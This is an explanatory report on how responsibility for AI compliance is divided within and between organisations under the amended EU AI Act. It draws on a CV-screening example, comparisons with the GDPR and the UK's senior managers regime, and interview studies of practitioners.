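# Who is responsible for AI compliance inside organisations

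## What AI compliance requires and what being responsible for it means

AI compliance means meeting the legal duties, binding standards and formal commitments that apply to an AI system or its maker, and being able to show it. Most of these duties fall on organisations, but people within them have to do the work, such as writing a risk assessment, and it may be unclear whose job that is.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the European Union's main law on AI, lists CV-sorting software as high-risk. Requirements for high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A company that sells such software must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and provide for logging. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system "shall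 technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. If the engineers expect the lawyers to specify the log, the lawyers regard it as a technical feature, and the product manager has never heard of it, the product could ship without a log even though everyone did their job as they understood it.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems, to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. However, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* that the Act does not specify where a software team should keep its list of risks, or whether the team, its product owner or someone else should handle human oversight of the system. They concluded from eleven interviews with practitioners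 that responsibility for AI compliance is "unassigned by default".

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem from interviews with fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK. Some departments did not want to own AI compliance, particularly maintaining documents, and thought another department should do it. Ten of the fifteen raised the need for clearer lines of responsibility. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and did not interview machine-learning engineers, so the study is weak evidence of how common the problem is, though decent evidence that it exists.

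### Compliance, ethics and safety

The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, qualities that roughly correspond to compliance, ethics and safety. Compliance concerns whether a system and its maker meet the rules, and whether the maker can prove it. Ethics concerns whether building or using the system is right, regardless of the rules. Safety concerns whether the system will hurt anyone through malfunction, attack or misuse.

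AI compliance overlaps heavily with AI ethics and safety, and the overlap has grown. Companies used to adopt ethical principles for AI voluntarily, with little outside checking, and critics accused some of them of "ethics washing". McCormack and colleagues describe the AI Act as turning many of the same concerns into enforceable law. Bias in a CV sorter, for example, is an ethical problem and may well be a legal one. The Act also sets requirements for robustness and cybersecurity, which are safety matters.

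The differences between the three are most visible when a company has to prove compliance. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, which was preparing for the Act although its products were not high-risk. Its developers looked for risks every day as they debugged, tested and reviewed code. This is real safety work, but the Act requires a formal process that an auditor can follow, and the developers saw such a process as rigid and disconnected from what they already did. The product already met another requirement, to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and the startup only had to document how. The opposite case, in which a company produces the required documents without changing how it builds or uses the system, is called performative compliance.

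Not everyone divides the subject the same way. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 300 references, uses "AI governance" as the umbrella term for the rules, practices and technologies that keep AI ethical, legal and socially beneficial. It separates the reliability of the model itself from harms in the outside world, such as privacy leaks and biased treatment, and then groups legal obligations and ethical concerns in a single layer.

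Many studies of engineers ask about ethics or privacy and never mention compliance. An engineer who says that fairness is somebody else's job might still regard logging as ordinary engineering, while another who cares a great deal about fairness might want nothing to do with the paperwork. Findings about perceived responsibility (what people say is their own job, as distinct from what the law or a job description assigns to them) therefore apply to compliance only to the extent that the study asked about something similar.

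### Responsible, accountable and liable

These words have no settled meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. The definitions here stay close to business usage.

Being responsible for a task means being expected to carry it out. The engineer whose manager tells her to build the CV sorter's log is responsible for building it, and she may share the work with colleagues.

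An accountable person has to answer for whether a task was done, whoever did it. If the head of product has to explain to the board why there is no log, the head of product is accountable, even if they were never expected to write the code. Managers who use a responsibility matrix, a table of tasks and people, normally allow several responsible people per task but exactly one accountable person. That person has "yes or no authority" over the task, a phrase Cranefield and Oren quote.

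Being liable means being exposed to a legal penalty or a claim for damages if someone breaches the duty. If a regulator can fine the company over the missing log, the company is liable, while the engineer and the head of product may face no more than internal criticism.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens the idea that an accountable actor owes explanations to a "forum", which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. In the case of the missing log, the head of product first reports to the board what happened. The board questions the report, and the head of product defends it or fills in the gaps. The board then decides whether to act, for example by issuing a reprimand or ordering a fix to the log before the next release. Cranefield and Oren, following the political scientist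 Jonathan Fox, would call accountability soft if the forum can demand answers but cannot act on them. A compliance officer who may ask engineers about missing logs but cannot delay a release is in roughly that position.

The accountable person also does not have to be the one who caused the problem. Cooper and colleagues note that an actor may be accountable because of its seniority, wealth or ability to explain what happened.

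"Responsible" has a further ambiguity that causes a lot of confusion. It can mean that someone has a task to do, as when the engineer is responsible for building the log. When it refers to the past, it usually means that someone's conduct led to a failure, as when the engineer is responsible for the log being empty. Philosophers call these forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. The second doesn't follow from the first, since the engineer may have built a working log that another team's update switched off.

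Whether someone deserves blame for a failure depends on what they knew, intended and were able to do, as well as on whether they caused it. Some of the professionals who spoke to McCormack and colleagues had noticed bias in their companies' systems but felt unable to act, because their leaders had dismissed such concerns before or seemed likely to. A company that gives people compliance tasks without the authority to carry them out will produce more cases like this.

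In this report "responsible" refers to tasks. Where the subject is fault for something that has already gone wrong, the word is "blame".

### The problem of many hands

Suppose the CV sorter goes on sale and ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. One group at the company decided that the software should look for people who resemble past hires, and another group picked the data. The developers trained many versions of the model and kept the one with the best overall accuracy, a figure that can hide poor results for a minority of applicants. Somebody else was supposed to monitor the results after release. All of them contributed to the outcome, and each can reasonably put some of the blame on the others.

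This is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, no single one seems answerable for it. Dennis Thompson had put the phrase in the title of a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum stated the problem for computing in 1996. Her observation was that the act which most visibly leads to a mishap often happens in a different place from the decision behind it. Cooper and colleagues, with Nissenbaum among them, set out the four levels at which she saw this happening:

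- Companies and other institutions produce software, and no one person there makes all the decisions.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a system, and often add parts that outsiders wrote.
- The finished system depends on other software, which may be unreliable itself.
- Hardware can fail too, and it may be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

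Machine learning makes responsibility harder to assign because developers often start from a model that another company has trained, and many people worked on that model too. It can then be unclear whether the original developer should have warned against a use or the later developer should have checked it. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical challenge that people can address, not as impossible in principle.

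Logs are part of how one would address Nissenbaum's problem, in which too many people contributed to a failure such as the biased ranking. Article 12 gives traceability as the purpose of its logging rule, so if nobody takes on the log, it will be harder to work out later who or what went wrong. The missing log is a different kind of failure, because nobody acted, each assuming that the task belonged to someone else. Naming a responsible person in advance deals with this failure fairly directly. It helps less with the biased ranking, because it gives investigators someone to ask, but that person may have had no way of knowing what the other groups were doing.

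### The people involved

The same job titles recur throughout the research on AI compliance. Companies differ in how they use them, but roughly:

- An engineer designs, builds, tests and maintains the system. Data scientists and machine-learning specialists count as engineers here.
- A product owner decides what a development team works on next, and in what order.
- Legal counsel works out which laws apply and advises the company on what they mean.
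- A compliance officer turns outside rules into company policy and checks that staff follow it. An AI governance officer does this for AI.
- A data protection officer advises on how the company handles personal data and monitors whether it obeys privacy law.
- An internal auditor checks the work of the others from a position independent of them, and usually reports to the board.
- The board oversees the company's management and answers to its owners.

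Large companies may have whole departments for some of these. At the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, Jarvers was both the AI governance officer and one of the researchers. They write that in small businesses without an AI governance officer, decisions about how to carry out the rules can fall to "whoever can spare the time".

### From industry to organisation to team

A rule passes through several of these people before it changes any code. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos distinguish three levels at which it becomes more concrete. Lawmakers and standards bodies set rules and standards for the industry, each organisation adapts these into its own policies and management systems, and a team of developers then implements them in code.

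The industry level is still incomplete for the logging rule. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the technical detail. The law presumes that a system which follows them complies with the requirements they cover. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In July 2026, the British standards body BSI announced a European standard on quality management at organisations that provide AI systems (*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). As of October, the European Parliament listed one harmonised standard as published, on that same subject, and the rest as still under development, so engineers had no harmonised standard to follow for logging.

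A company might write an organisation-wide AI policy and obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The startup had obtained the certificate. It attests that an organisation has processes for governing AI, but the Act's requirements apply to each AI system, including what it must log and what its documentation must contain. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that a company can hold the certificate while its developers remain unaware of the requirements for their own product. They call this gap between company policy and the team's daily practice the "last mile" challenge, after the final stretch of a delivery route, which takes far more effort than its length suggests.

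At the startup, the logging rule eventually became an ordinary task in the developers' tracker, which was to set up Langfuse, an open-source tool that records what an AI system does. This was easy because the developers already wanted such a tool to trace errors that customers reported. Technical documentation was much harder to justify to them, because they judged its value beyond compliance to be "negligible".

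How much compliance work belongs at the team level is open to dispute. Schrader and colleagues want teams to add compliance tasks to their existing checklists and meetings, including the regular meeting where they review how they have been working. One of their interviewees objected to discussing new regulation in that meeting, saying that such topics "require organizational coordination". That seems right for deciding whether the Act covers a product, since one team's answer could commit the whole company. It is less convincing for deciding which events the log should record, since the engineers probably know more about that than anyone above them.

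## How the law divides duties among organisations, and when it names a person

Before a company can assign tasks under the EU AI Act, it has to know which duties it has. These depend on its role, and a single system usually involves several companies in different roles. Suppose the CV sorter involves three private companies in the EU. Company A trains a general-purpose AI model, one that can serve many different tasks. Company B builds a CV-screening tool on A's model and sells it under B's name. Employer C buys the tool and uses it to rank job applicants.

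### The amended law and its dates

Much of the published guidance on the Act gives outdated dates because the EU amended the law in 2026. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, in a package known as the digital omnibus. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

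The delay covers most of the provisions that matter here: Article 17 on quality management, Article 25 on supply chains and Article 26 on deployers. It does not help company A because, as the law firm Steptoe points out, the amendments did not defer the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI, has applied since February 2025, although the omnibus weakened it.

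Older products get a further exemption. If B puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to it, even for copies that B sells later. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A company that updates its software every few weeks probably can't rely on the exemption for long, so from here on we assume that the rules apply to B's tool in full.

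### What A, B and C each have to do

B is the provider of the CV-screening tool. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. B is still the provider even though it did not train the model inside the tool. According to the glossary of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the Act calls a company in this position a "downstream provider". The term covers anyone whose AI system integrates a model, whether their own or another company's.

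The Act exempts some systems on its list of high-risk uses from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A program that converted CVs into a common format might qualify, although B would still have to document its reasoning before selling it. A tool that ranks applicants almost certainly would not, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people. B could not avoid the high-risk rules by giving the tool away either, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts free and open-source systems in general, but not high-risk ones.

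B therefore has to do most of the work. *Article 16*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the Act's list of duties for providers. The broadest is to ensure that the system meets every requirement for high-risk systems. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. B also needs a quality management system and has to check the tool against the requirements before selling it. For recruitment software, B can do this conformity assessment without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, B has to monitor how the tool performs, correct it if it does not comply, and report serious incidents.

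C is the deployer, because it uses the tool under its own authority in its professional activity. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which the omnibus left unchanged, requires C to follow B's instructions, assign people to oversee the tool, monitor how the tool works, and keep the logs under C's control for at least six months. To the extent that C controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them. If it also uses the tool on its own staff, say to choose whom to promote, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

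Suppose C's recruiters notice that the tool ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. If C has reason to think that the tool, used as instructed, endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both B and the authorities without undue delay. The ranking probably gives C such a reason.

Deployers may underestimate these duties. A practitioner writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception among companies preparing for Article 26. This is one adviser's impression of clients, not a survey, but the mistake is easy to make because B's list is much longer than C's.

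C's duties also depend on what kind of employer it is and where it operates. If C were a public hospital, it would have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and it could not use the tool if B had failed to register it. The omnibus lets such deployers refer to their existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. Member states can keep or pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI, so a company with offices in several countries may have more than one set of rules to follow.

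A, the provider of a general-purpose model, has different duties. It must maintain technical documentation, give companies like B the information they need to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. These duties do not make A answerable under the Act for whether B's tool meets the high-risk requirements. B does not normally become a model provider by fine-tuning A's model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested, as a rough threshold, that B would become one if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

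If B were a Canadian company, there might also be an importer, an EU business that first puts the tool on the EU market under B's name. Steptoe's *Obligations for Importers / Distributors / Authorized Representatives of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists what the importer must verify, including that B has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the technical documentation. The importer must also put its own name and address on the product. A distributor is any other company in the supply chain that makes the tool available, such as a reseller. It must check that the tool comes with the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions. Importers and distributors don't have to test the tool again, but they must not pass it on if they have reason to think it does not comply.

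One company can hold several roles. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it must then fulfil the duties of all of them. If B used its own tool to hire engineers, it would be both provider and deployer.

Corporate structure can also change who the supervisor is. Under the omnibus, if A and B belonged to the same group, the European Union's AI Office, part of the Commission, would supervise B's tool instead of a national authority. A national authority would still supervise C, an unrelated customer.

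### When another company becomes the provider

If C instead puts its own name on B's tool, so that applicants see C's brand when they upload their CVs, C becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25*, even though B wrote all the code.

C takes on the provider's duties in Article 16. It needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, and it has to register and monitor the system. C is still the deployer, so it also keeps its duties under Article 26. B stops being the provider of that specific system but remains the provider of the tool it sells to everyone else.

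B still has to help C, because C could hardly document a system that it had no part in building. The original Act required the first provider to cooperate closely with the new one. The omnibus specified what this includes where relevant: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing and validation. The duty does not override trade secrets, so B and C could still disagree about how much B has to reveal.

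The rule on rebranding applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. B and C could therefore agree that B will keep doing the provider's work. The wording is less clear on whether such a contract would also decide which of them an authority could fine.

C could also become the provider by substantially modifying the tool. Suppose C keeps B's name on the tool but retrains it on C's own past hires. The Act counts a change as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If B had planned for customers to retrain the tool and had assessed the effects, C would probably remain a deployer. Otherwise, a data scientist at C could make the company a provider without realising it.

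The remaining way to become a provider is to change a system's purpose. Suppose C sets up A's general-purpose chatbot to score CVs instead of buying B's tool. The chatbot was not a high-risk system when A released it, but C has given it a purpose on the high-risk list, so C becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This is probably the easiest way to become one by accident, since it takes no programming and perhaps no new purchase. It is less clear whether C becomes a provider if a single recruiter pastes a few CVs into the chatbot without the company's knowledge.

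C might also get less help in this case, because the first provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A could say so in its terms of use, and C would then have all the duties of a provider for a system whose training and testing it knows little about. B could not have used this exemption when C rebranded B's tool, because that tool was high-risk from the start.

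If a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, and is sold with it under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer counts as the system's provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains the inclusion of product manufacturers as a way to cover every company that exercises control over an AI system.

Article 25 also affects A and B when nobody changes roles. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply what goes into it must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The original wording covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The omnibus added AI models, which removes any doubt that B needs such an agreement with A.

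Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. So if A publishes its model for anyone to download, B still needs a written agreement with A, even though A may not know that B exists. It is unclear whether a licence could serve as that agreement. The requirement also has no opt-out like the one for first providers. Read literally, the Act could allow A to refuse to cooperate with C over the chatbot but still require A, as the supplier of an AI system, to have a written agreement with C. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which could settle this.

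The omnibus also increased the penalties for breaching these rules. It added the duties to cooperate and to make a written agreement to the list of duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The new entry refers to "providers and operators", which seems to include A, as a provider, but a firm that only labels training data for B may be neither.

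### What the Act requires inside the organisation

All of these duties belong to organisations. The Act leaves them largely free to decide who does the work, with a few exceptions.

The most direct requirement is the accountability framework in Article 17. As the provider, B must have written policies and procedures on twelve matters, including design, testing, data management, incident reporting and communication with authorities. The accountability framework is the thirteenth item in the European Commission's text and has to cover the other twelve. B therefore has to decide and record, for instance, who reports a serious incident. It does not have to choose a person with any particular title, and the wording does not stop it from listing job titles instead of names.

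A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, suggests who could take each item. It proposes someone with a legal background for the compliance strategy, members of the design team for design and development, a quality manager for incident reports and a member of the compliance team for records. It also recommends that the people who designed a system should not test it. The guide is inconsistent on risk management. Its summary table gives the task to a chief data officer or the system's owner, while the detailed text suggests a chief risk officer. Both are defensible, and Article 17 would allow either.

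The omnibus explicitly allows small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, to implement Article 17 in proportion to their size, provided that they still protect people to the required level. It also lets most small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version of some elements, which was previously available only to the very smallest. AESIA suggests that in a small company the manager of the AI system might handle both data management and risk management. This is realistic, but that person would have many tasks and probably little time for each.

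C does not need an accountability framework while it is only a deployer. It must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the instructions, but the Act expressly leaves it free to organise its own resources. However, C must assign human oversight to natural persons (human beings, not a department or company) who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and it must support them.

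B must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. C has to make that possible in practice. Even a recruiter who understands the tool perfectly lacks authority if they need a director's permission to depart from its ranking, and lacks support if they have only a few seconds per applicant. Overseeing the tool does not make a person liable under the Act, and if C chooses someone unsuitable, C is in breach.

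Article 4 covers more staff but requires less. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Legislators justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. A reasonable training course for C's recruiters would probably satisfy Article 4 but not necessarily Article 26, which requires the people who oversee the CV-screening tool to be competent to do so.

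The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, has a more detailed scheme for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the relevant commitment. Developers of these models who sign the code must divide up four responsibilities. Roughly, a body at the top supervises the whole process (risk oversight), somebody manages the risks (risk ownership), others help and keep watch (support and monitoring), and others check whether the arrangements are adequate (assurance).

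A must also describe this division in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough money, staff, information and computing power. That goes further than Article 17, under which a company could assign a task to an employee who can't realistically do it, at least until something goes wrong. But the code still lets A choose these people.

### Laws that require a named person

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. It also requires one in organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must publish the officer's contact details and give them to the regulator.

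The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator. The GDPR protects their independence. They report directly to the highest level of management, nobody may instruct them on how to do these tasks, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise them for doing them. They may have other duties only if these create no conflict of interest. In a 2023 case involving the German company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection officer cannot also have tasks that involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data.

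Suppose C has such an officer, who advises against using the CV-screening tool. C's management must ask for the officer's advice when it assesses the tool's effect on applicants' privacy, but it may use the tool anyway. If the regulator later finds a breach, C is liable. European data protection authorities state in their guidelines that the officer is not personally responsible for the organisation's failure to comply. In general compliance terms, the officer is responsible for advising and monitoring, while the organisation remains accountable for what it does with the advice.

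This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to have someone inside the company who can speak freely, but it does not solve the problem of the missing log. If C made its data protection officer responsible for running the CV-screening tool, the officer would be monitoring their own decisions, which the rule on conflicts of interest is meant to prevent.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, by contrast, makes individual managers in financial firms responsible for specific parts of the business. It began with banks in 2016 and expanded to most other regulated financial firms in 2019. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to certain senior roles, and each of these managers has a statement setting out their responsibilities. Larger firms must also keep a map of how the statements fit together, which makes gaps and overlaps easier to see.

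If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. The original legislation would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament removed this requirement in 2016. Penalties include fines and bans from working in the industry.

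TSB, a British bank, shows how this can work for technology. In 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed badly and left many of them unable to use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. He still had a duty to supervise the work the bank had outsourced, and the regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed its main IT supplier properly, including checking whether the supplier was ready to run the new system.

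The AI Act has no equivalent. If B fails to keep a log, an authority can fine B, and B's accountability framework may help the authority find out who was meant to keep it. Any consequences for that person are up to B or to other laws. The British regime covers only the financial sector, and even at a bank, a biased CV-screening tool would not necessarily breach a financial rule.

In a 2022 discussion paper, the UK's financial regulators asked whether firms should have a dedicated senior manager for AI. They reported the following year that most respondents thought existing governance structures, including the senior managers regime, were sufficient. Many of the respondents were banks and industry bodies, which had little reason to ask for more personal liability.

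## How a legal duty becomes someone's task inside a company

Article 10 of the AI Act requires company B to use relevant and sufficiently representative data for its CV-screening tool and to examine that data for biases. Suppose B trained the tool mainly on the CVs of people under 40. Somebody at B has to notice this and get it fixed.

Getting from the law to the data usually takes about six steps, though companies merge or skip some of them. The jobs in the table are typical but not compulsory.

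| Step | What it produces in this case | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reading | A judgement that the tool is high-risk and that Article 10 applies | Legal counsel, sometimes with an outside law firm |
| Written requirement | A testable statement of how many older applicants the data must include | A compliance or AI governance officer, or a requirements engineer |
| Engineering task | An entry in the team's tracker to measure ages in the data and collect more CVs if necessary | The product owner schedules it and a data scientist does it |
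| Evidence | A dated record of what the data scientist checked, found and changed | The same data scientist |
| Sign-off | A decision that the evidence is good enough for release | Legal or compliance staff, with a senior manager |
| Upkeep | A new check whenever the data or the model changes | In principle the product owner, in practice often nobody in particular |

### Reading the law

B's lawyers first have to decide whether the duty applies. Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025), in *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, interviewed seven AI experts in Germany about this in July and August 2024, as the Act was entering into force. The experts found it hard to tell which risk category some systems belonged to. One described a flowchart for checking whether the Act affected a process. Another worried that two companies could assess the same facts and reach different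 conclusions.

Outside help was scarce. An interviewee at an IT company with more than 100,000 employees said they would in theory need a law firm specialising in AI, but such firms had huge waiting lists.

All seven described what they expected from a new law before they had any experience of its enforcement, so some of this confusion has probably cleared up. A simpler problem, that nobody asks the lawyers, may last longer. One interviewee, the lead AI engineer at a small real estate company, thought many programmers lacked an overview of what the Act involved and didn't know where to find out. If a product team at B adds a ranking feature to an old CV database and sees it as a routine update, the legal department may never hear of it.

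*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of fifteen people working on AI projects, carried out in early 2026 after ten expert interviews. Fourteen rated the Act as at least "rather important" to their organisation or projects, but only about two fifths felt confident about what it says. The respondents were volunteers, many of them probably already interested in the Act, so people elsewhere may well know less about it.

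### Writing a requirement that someone can test

An engineer can't test whether data is "sufficiently representative" until someone has decided whom it should represent, how to measure that, and how close the match must be. Requirements engineers, who specify what a system has to do, usually work this out in stages. They might start with a general requirement that the training data should reflect the people likely to apply, then refine it into a specific one, such as a maximum difference between the share of over-50s in the data and their share among applicants. They also record which article of the law each requirement came from, so that an auditor can trace each test back to the law.

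At the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, the developers started from a list of 14 requirements rather than from the Act itself. The researchers had condensed the provisions most relevant to developers, including Articles 9 to 15, into this list and grouped the requirements under six headings. They drew on earlier work for which Jarvers had consulted legal scholars about ambiguous passages, and they did not intend the list to cover everything the Act requires. Using such a list seems sensible for a team of about ten, but it gives whoever writes the list a lot of influence, because developers who see nothing else can't tell what is missing.

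Sometimes engineers receive a requirement that is as vague as it was in the law. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with fourteen practitioners in the EU about data quality under the GDPR and the AI Act. Ten worked with data, mostly as data scientists or engineers, and four did legal and compliance work in the audit industry. The interviewers described hypothetical situations, such as a model that performs badly for some groups of people, and asked participants what their teams would realistically do.

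Several participants said attempts to fix unfair results rarely had clear criteria for success. Collecting more data or redesigning the model takes time, and a fix can reduce accuracy for everyone else. Without a threshold the model has to meet, the engineers have to argue for the delay themselves. One participant, who worked at a bank, said, "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live."

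### Who takes the task

A clear requirement still needs someone to act on it. Schrader and colleagues report that the most common obstacle in their interviews was that nobody owned compliance, or that people only assumed someone did. A data analyst described one such assumption to Wang and Groth. The analyst's team thought the legal department was supposed to review certain procedures, but "Legal thought we were controlling it."

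In those interviews, the data teams wanted to take part in compliance earlier, and the legal staff wanted to join projects sooner so they could give more useful advice. But they mostly worked together informally, when a release or an audit was close and changes to the data were already expensive.

McCormack and colleagues held fifteen structured interviews, each about an hour long, in Ireland and the UK. All the participants worked at organisations where AI was already part of core business processes. Ten raised the need for clearer lines of responsibility, ten described departments that worked in silos and communicated too little with one another, and ten said that they had to have blind faith in third parties' compliance.

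Participants said that compliance teams were often cut off from the departments they were supposed to oversee. Those departments sometimes wanted another department to take responsibility for compliance, which they saw as administration that distracted them from their main goals. Participants in marketing operations and business development tended to see outside providers or the compliance department as accountable, while technical participants talked more about risks in the systems themselves. Some organisations had set up steering committees to bring the departments together.

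The three counts of ten overlap, so they are not separate measurements. Eight people complained about both silos and unclear responsibility. The paper's list of participants shows that all nine people at companies with fewer than 40,000 employees wanted clearer lines of responsibility, but only one of the six at larger companies did. The text does not discuss this difference. Perhaps very large companies have already made responsibilities clear. But four of the five people who did not raise the issue worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, so the reason may instead be that people in those jobs have clearer duties than their colleagues. Fifteen interviews are too few to tell which explanation is right.

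Six participants worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, three worked in data analytics, and the rest had jobs such as product design and customer support. The sample included no machine-learning engineers, so the study is weak evidence about the people who build the models.

If B had bought its training CVs from a data vendor, blind faith in third parties would be a risk. Four participants were concerned that vendors misrepresent whether people have consented to the use of their data. Others pointed out that even visiting a supplier's site would not really show whether its governance could be trusted. B's data scientist could do the task perfectly and still rely on a false statement from the vendor.

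The practitioners in Schrader and colleagues' study thought that the whole team had to share the work of compliance. They rejected making one person responsible for all of it, whether that was the product owner, a compliance officer or the Scrum Master, who helps a team follow its working method. A team can share the work and still have one accountable person, but if it names no one, the legal duty remains unassigned.

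Even when a task is assigned to someone, that person has to fit it around other work. In Lai and colleagues' survey, seven of the fifteen respondents reported spending less than ten hours a month working out legal obligations and checking that projects met them. The interviewees from industry said people often handled work on the AI Act on a best-effort basis. This probably means they do it after work that has a deadline.

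### Keeping evidence

Suppose the data scientist finds too few older applicants in the data and adds more of their CVs, but keeps no record of doing so. B may have met the requirement but can't show that it did.

One of Wang and Groth's participants, who checks models at a bank, spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. The participant joked that they would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to reconstruct a dataset's full history. When somebody asked why a model used certain information about people, the team often had to piece the answer together manually, which is the "detective work" in the paper's title.

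Part of the difficulty is that many people handle the data before it reaches those who train the model. The engineers who first collect and clean it may not know which parts will be needed later. At B, they might delete graduation dates to save space, unaware that a colleague would need them to estimate applicants' ages. The colleague could not then do the check, even though nobody had refused to help.

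Many teams also leave this work until an audit is near or something has gone wrong. One engineer said their team drew diagrams of where its data came from only "when something goes wrong." Another participant said teams discover during audits that their documents contradict one another. The participants monitored and tested their models to check performance, but they rarely had a system for turning the results into evidence an auditor could use.

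Better tools could help a lot with collecting evidence and maintaining documentation. None of the fifteen respondents to Lai and colleagues' survey had automated evidence collection, and six relied on documented reviews using checklists, tables or wikis. Two of Wang and Groth's participants said that AI assistants could summarise code but could not keep documentation up to date as a system changed. Those interviews took place between April and December 2025, and newer AI agents can probably do much more of this work. They would still struggle to recover the reason for a decision if nobody wrote it down at the time.

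### Signing off

Before the release, someone at B has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. B is allowed to carry out the conformity assessment for recruitment software itself, so the people judging the evidence may work for the company that wants to sell the product.

Participants in McCormack and colleagues' study said that company bonuses often depended on meeting objectives such as getting systems certified. Because the process relied heavily on good faith, they said, employees could earn the bonus by doing the bare minimum or even by lying. The checks tended to focus more on whether documents existed than on whether they were any good, so the bonuses were likely to encourage performative compliance.

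Outside auditors were only a partial solution. Companies pay them, and two participants described auditors facing financial pressure to approve compliance. In some cases the auditor discussed the findings with the company before writing the official report, which gave the company a chance to influence it.

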